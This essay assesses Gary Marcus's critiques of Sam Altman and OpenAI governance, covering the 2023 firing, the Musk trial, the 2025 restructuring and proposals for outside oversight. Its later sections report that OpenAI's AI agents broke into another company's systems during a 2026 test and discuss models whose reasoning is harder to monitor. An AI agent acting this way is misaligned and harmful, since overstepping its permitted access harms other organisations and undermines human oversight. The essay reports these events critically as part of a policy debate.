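Altman also told Farrow about being a people pleaser and said he had changed over time. Farrow thought he was facing the consequences of the habit more sincerely than before, and was inclined to disagree with the critics who call him Machiavellian. The two reporters spent months on sexual allegations that Altman's rivals were spreading, in some cases through intermediaries paid by Musk, and found no evidence for them. Their willingness to discard damaging stories is a good reason to take seriously the ones they kept. Even so, they treated the claims in the memos by Sutskever and others as allegations. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations."

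### What the trial decided

Musk's lawyers wanted jurors to hear this evidence because it made Altman look untrustworthy. Toner testified by video that the old board fired Altman over "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause." She said the pattern concerned his honesty and candor and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). A former director said Altman had fueled a "toxic culture of lying" at the company (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

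Altman testified on May 12 and disputed testimony that depicted him as dishonest. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not" (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). Almost anyone would have to give the same answer, so it doesn't help assess any particular allegation.

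Six days later, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that she said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the verdict and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

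Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explained that the deadline question had to be settled first, so the case ended before the jurors could weigh the merits. Musk's two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, concerned what OpenAI's leaders did with a charity and whether they profited unfairly. A jury could have ruled for either side on both claims without deciding whether Altman misled Toner about GPT-4. OpenAI's win therefore doesn't clear Altman of the old board's charge about his candor, and no court has ruled on the sworn testimony against him.

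### What Altman told the public

Whether Altman misled the public is a separate question from whether he misled the board. Marcus's best example of Altman misleading the public is still the answer Altman gave the Senate, "I have no equity in OpenAI," which left out his indirect stake through Y Combinator. Three years later, Altman confirmed in court that he had that stake, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

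Marcus therefore had his facts right, even though Altman's answer was literally true. The answer is more troubling now because it resembles what Toner complained about with the Startup Fund, which Altman still legally owned when he testified. In both cases he reportedly gave people the impression that he had no financial interest and left out a holding they would have wanted to know about. The resemblance makes Toner's account somewhat easier to believe.

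### Marcus's claims of vindication

In November 2025, in *Sam Altman's pants are totally on fire*, Marcus wrote that the board had fired Altman for the reason it gave, that the books by Hao and Hagey "pretty much confirm this" and that Sutskever's deposition "ought to seal the deal." Most of the post was about a new accusation, which concerned Altman's candor toward the public rather than the board. Altman had written that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, and Marcus replied that a week earlier the company had asked the White House science office to consider federal loan guarantees. How bad this looks depends on whether both statements concerned the same kind of guarantee.

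In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, published the following April, Marcus again claimed vindication. He presented the *New Yorker* investigation as confirming concerns "first raised here," as his subtitle put it, and used it to renew his call for outside review of Altman's decisions. The subtitle gives him too much credit, because the old board raised the main concern in its announcement, before Marcus had written about the firing.

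Marcus was right about the directors' motive. They fired Altman because they no longer trusted what he told them, and Toner has now said so under oath, which is consistent with the WilmerHale summary. There is good evidence that Altman withheld things from them, especially about the Startup Fund. The evidence that he lied to them is weaker, because the two most serious examples rest mainly on the directors' own accounts and Hagey's reporting. Sutskever's deposition doesn't settle the matter, because it confirms what he believed but also includes his admission of how little of it he had checked.

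Marcus first guessed that the board fired Altman after discovering something about one of his other companies. Later evidence has not supported this. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers brought up OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has a stake, including the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Marcus's worry about conflicts of interest was reasonable, but neither Toner nor Sutskever is reported to have given such a deal as the reason for the firing. The closest match, the Startup Fund, was one complaint among several.

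Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified that he was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam," which happened after several directors left for other reasons. Marcus took the haste of the firing as a sign of a sudden discovery. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed, but thought this was because the board was inexperienced.

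## Whether the nonprofit board failed, and the outside oversight Marcus wants

Marcus's argument about governance depends on whether OpenAI's directors could stop Altman, not on what he told them. Altman had offered their power over him as a reason to trust the company, telling Bloomberg in the summer of 2023, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." The directors had the legal right to fire him, but investors had the money and employees could leave, and the directors backed down within five days. Marcus concluded that nobody should trust OpenAI, or any company like it, to regulate itself.

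Marcus had made most of this argument by Sunday, November 19, while Altman's allies were still negotiating his return. In a post that Mollman quoted, he wrote that a board "with no financial interest was supposed to look out for humanity," but that the "nominally subordinate for-profit" was now pushing the board out, so the tail "appears to have wagged the dog."

On Tuesday evening Marcus told Colwell that OpenAI was "a failed experiment" and would probably not survive, because a nonprofit that took venture capitalists' money was bound to end up in conflict with them. But the next morning, with Altman back, he wrote to Colwell, "A ton of drama, a very good outcome." He expected the settlement to bring more checks and balances, and hoped the new board would add some scientists. Yet his December essay quoted his own earlier post describing the affair as a "coup of the board by Altman," which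 is hard to reconcile with calling the outcome very good.

Marcus's optimism ended on May 30, 2024, when Taylor and Summers defended Altman in *The Economist*. In his reply, Marcus called the board "our last and only line of defense" if Altman did something dangerous for money, and said he had lost confidence in it. He wrote that OpenAI should dissolve the nonprofit, as the consumer group Public Citizen had urged, if it could not assemble directors who would keep its promises.

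The judgment in the cheerful email was the least justified of these, since three of the four directors who had stood up to Altman had just lost their seats. Marcus's diagnosis stayed much the same throughout, but he kept changing his mind about whether the remaining directors could make up for the weakness he had seen.

### Why the board lost

Legally, the directors could have refused to settle, and Altman could not have removed them. They settled to keep the company from losing its staff. Toner had reportedly said that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, but Marcus took the settlement as proof that she and the others preferred to save the company. So they could get rid of Altman only by sacrificing the company, and everyone negotiating with them could see that they didn't want to.

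A more capable board might have found a less damaging way to act. David Shrier of Imperial College Business School, who has sat on several technology companies' boards, called the episode "a colossal failure of governance" in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. He thought OpenAI had grown too large and complex for its directors to oversee. In a commentary, the business school IMD criticized "desperate amateurishness," and WilmerHale later noted the directors' haste and secrecy.

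But if the directors had warned Microsoft in advance, Microsoft could have tried to block them, and Altman could have started organizing against them. A board that fires a popular chief executive against investors' wishes has to give up either surprise or support. The old board's worst mistake was not publishing a documented example of Altman misleading them. Even one, released that weekend, might have made some employees hesitate before signing the letter.

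Marcus puts more weight on the employees' financial interest. In *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate* (2024), an excerpt from his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, he infers that they rallied to Altman mainly to save the sale of their shares. He cites a Business Insider report that nobody really wanted to follow Altman to Microsoft. That report hurts his larger argument about as much as it helps. If the employees were bluffing, a firmer board could perhaps have stood by its decision and kept most of its staff, though the directors had no safe way to find out.

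Jeremy Kahn, a Fortune journalist whose analysis Marcus shared that Sunday, had a simpler explanation. He called OpenAI's structure "a time bomb" because the company relied on Microsoft for most of its cash and computing power, and so had in effect given Microsoft control. This explains a lot, since Microsoft's job offer also made the employees' threat credible. On Monday, Nadella told interviewers that Microsoft would never again let OpenAI's board surprise it.

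These explanations are compatible. The directors' mistakes made their defeat quick and humiliating, but any board would have faced the same employees and investor. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has long worried about AI, said, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." He thought it was at least useful for people to know this.

Marcus's argument is weakest at its last step, where he generalizes from one company to the whole industry. "These companies can't even govern themselves," he told Colwell, though he had seen only one fail. Still, OpenAI's founders had designed its structure to put the mission ahead of money. If directors with no duty to shareholders couldn't put the mission first, directors who answer to shareholders are even less likely to. That is a good reason to doubt self-regulation, but it doesn't show that governments would do better.

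Toner and McCauley reached a similar conclusion. In their May 2024 *Economist* article, quoted by Transformer, they wrote that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) reports that they called for governments to regulate AI companies. Their claim is more careful than Marcus's, because they wrote "reliably" while he called self-regulation "an absurd idea." They had experienced the pressure firsthand as board members, but the conclusion also suits them, because their own mistakes matter less if no board could have succeeded.

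### What the 2025 restructuring changed

OpenAI soon proposed to end the nonprofit's control, though not for Marcus's reasons. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities, and both pressed the company to reconsider. OpenAI revised the plan, but in May 2025 it was still defending itself against a petition from nonprofits and labor leaders. It told California's attorney general that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus (OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025)).

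Both attorneys general declined to object to the revised plan that October. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and the nonprofit kept control of it. Microsoft received about 27 percent of the new company, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from it, Fortune (2025) reported.

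The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the conditions. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk rules would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the same information as its members.

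The committee's power to halt a release, which dates from 2024, is an improvement on what the old board had. Directors who distrusted Altman's account of a safety review could now hold back the product without firing him. Delaying a release would be much less likely to provoke a revolt than dismissing the chief executive.

California's attorney general also gained a formal role. OpenAI must give him 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or mission, and senior executives must be available to meet his office every quarter. He can hire experts to examine such changes at the nonprofit's expense. The old board had no similar support from an outside authority in 2023.

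However, the power to appoint and remove directors already existed, and the mission has lost some protection. Under the 2019 terms, the company's duty to its charter always came before investors' interests. Now that strict rule covers only safety and security, and Bracy (2026) and her co-author Orson Aguilar point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the company's articles do not define those terms. The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of stock, separate from its 26 percent financial stake, and its directors may give up that special stock.

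Those directors are also mostly the same people who sit on the company's board. Only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year. They are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second such director. If the nonprofit's board wanted to overrule the company's, most of its members would be overruling a board they also sit on. The agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide who counts as independent.

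Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory," because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try once, when it fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, which does little to support OpenAI's claim that the nonprofit controls the business.

The nonprofit also has a financial reason for restraint. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Halting an important product could cost the charity far more than it has ever given away.

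The restructuring made it easier for the nonprofit to exercise its control and for outsiders to check that control, but it did little about the pressures that defeated the old board. Employees can still leave together, and OpenAI still needs enormous amounts of outside money.

### What Marcus would put in its place

Marcus had proposed an alternative before the board failed. At the Senate hearing in May 2023, he asked for a new federal agency that could review AI systems before release, monitor them afterward and recall faulty ones. He modeled it on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. According to Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing*, he told the senators that somebody needed to have "their eyeballs on" any product a company planned to give to 100 million people. He also wanted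 a network of independent scientists to examine systems before the public got them.

At the same hearing, Altman supported a new agency and licenses for powerful models, as The Decoder reported. This reassured Marcus only briefly, and within a month Marcus (2023) was warning in *Controlling AI* about how government oversight could go wrong. His main worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it should regulate. Large companies can afford licenses and lawyers, and if they help write the rules, they may write ones that smaller rivals can't meet.

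Penguin's *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) expanded the Senate proposals into eight suggestions, ranging from data rights to tax reform and including several layers of AI oversight. When Marcus endorsed Toner and McCauley's article in May 2024, he added that most governments lack expertise and hear constantly from lobbyists. He wrote that "regulatory capture is the default" and that "without independent scientists in the loop, with a real voice, we are lost." According to GeekWire, he told a Seattle audience that government leaders often met company leaders with no independent scientist present.

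By September 2026, Marcus wanted more drastic oversight. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test that July, he at first urged calm, saying ordinary security precautions could probably have prevented the break-in. Then he learned of another incident that OpenAI had reportedly kept quiet for weeks. In *Pause OpenAI, now*, Marcus (2026) called on Congress to investigate the company and consider sanctioning or even pausing it. He suggested receivership as a model, in which an outsider would temporarily control OpenAI until it fixed its core problems, and said he would not trust the company until Altman and Brockman were gone.

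Later that month, The New York Times reported that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the July incident. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the company should replace its management and that the board should be liable if it did nothing.

Receivership is the least developed of his proposals, and his own account of 2023 is a good argument against it. A receiver would have legal control of OpenAI, but employees could still leave and suppliers would still have the computers, which was roughly the old board's position. A court's backing would help, but it couldn't make researchers stay. The agency he proposed in 2023 is better suited to the problem, because employees who left would face the same rules at their next employer. Nicolas Moës of the Future Society, a think tank, made a related point in the week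 of Altman's return: "Governments are the only ones who can say no to investors."

### The objections, and what governments have done

Some critics doubt that governments would oversee AI well. A reviewer of the book argued in the Washington Free Beacon's *AI in the Crosshairs* that industry associations could set independent, enforceable guidelines better than national or global agencies. Marcus's reply, that "the fox can't guard the henhouse," is a slogan, but it has some force here. An association depends on its members for money, so it would face the same pressure that defeated OpenAI's board.

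The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine* attacks schemes like this for entangling business with government. Marcus has a similar fear of regulatory capture, but he wants scientists to watch the regulators, while the institute wants less regulation. He answered the complaint that rules kill innovation in The Deep View by saying that drug companies have not given up because of the FDA. His example shows that an industry can live with strict review, but not that the review is cheap or that small companies could afford it.

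His answer about scientists doesn't settle who would choose them, which is the hardest question. Scientists chosen by companies would not be independent, and those chosen by politicians might share the politicians' priorities. Marcus's complaints in September 2026 show the difficulty. Brockman had said that the White House vetted and approved OpenAI's newest model, but Marcus thought it should never have passed because its reasoning was harder to monitor. He added that nobody outside knew what the White House was checking. Publishing the criteria would help, as would fixed terms for reviewers and a ban on their taking industry money.

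Reviewers would also need the power to demand records. The old board complained that it could not rely on what Altman told it, and outsiders start with even less information than directors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI answered questions from two House Democrats about the July incident without handing over the logs.

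Marcus's 2023 proposal concerned systems about to reach the public, but the July incident involved experimental models that OpenAI was still testing. An agency that reviewed only finished products would have come too late. His comparison with drugs could cover this case, since American drug companies need the FDA's permission before they test a new drug on people.

The European Union has come closest to adopting what Marcus proposed. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model in the EU market. Marcus praised a draft of the act in November 2023 but feared that lawmakers were about to gut it. OpenAI reported the July incident to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which also cites assessments that American state laws may be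 poorly equipped for such events. Olson (2025) noted in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* that Britain has government researchers who test models, but that companies take part voluntarily.

Congress has not created the agency Marcus asked for. In October 2026, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep its voluntary pause on its most capable models until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

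The two states that approved the restructuring have gone further. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about a year after approving the restructuring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit as a defendant alongside the company it controls and accuses OpenAI of thwarting the state's investigation. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had dealt constructively with Bonta's office.

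Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He sued under unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which apply to all kinds of businesses. If he wins, a court could end up supervising how OpenAI tests its models. That would be closer to the receivership Marcus suggested than anything else governments have attempted so far, though it would not by itself remove Altman or the board.
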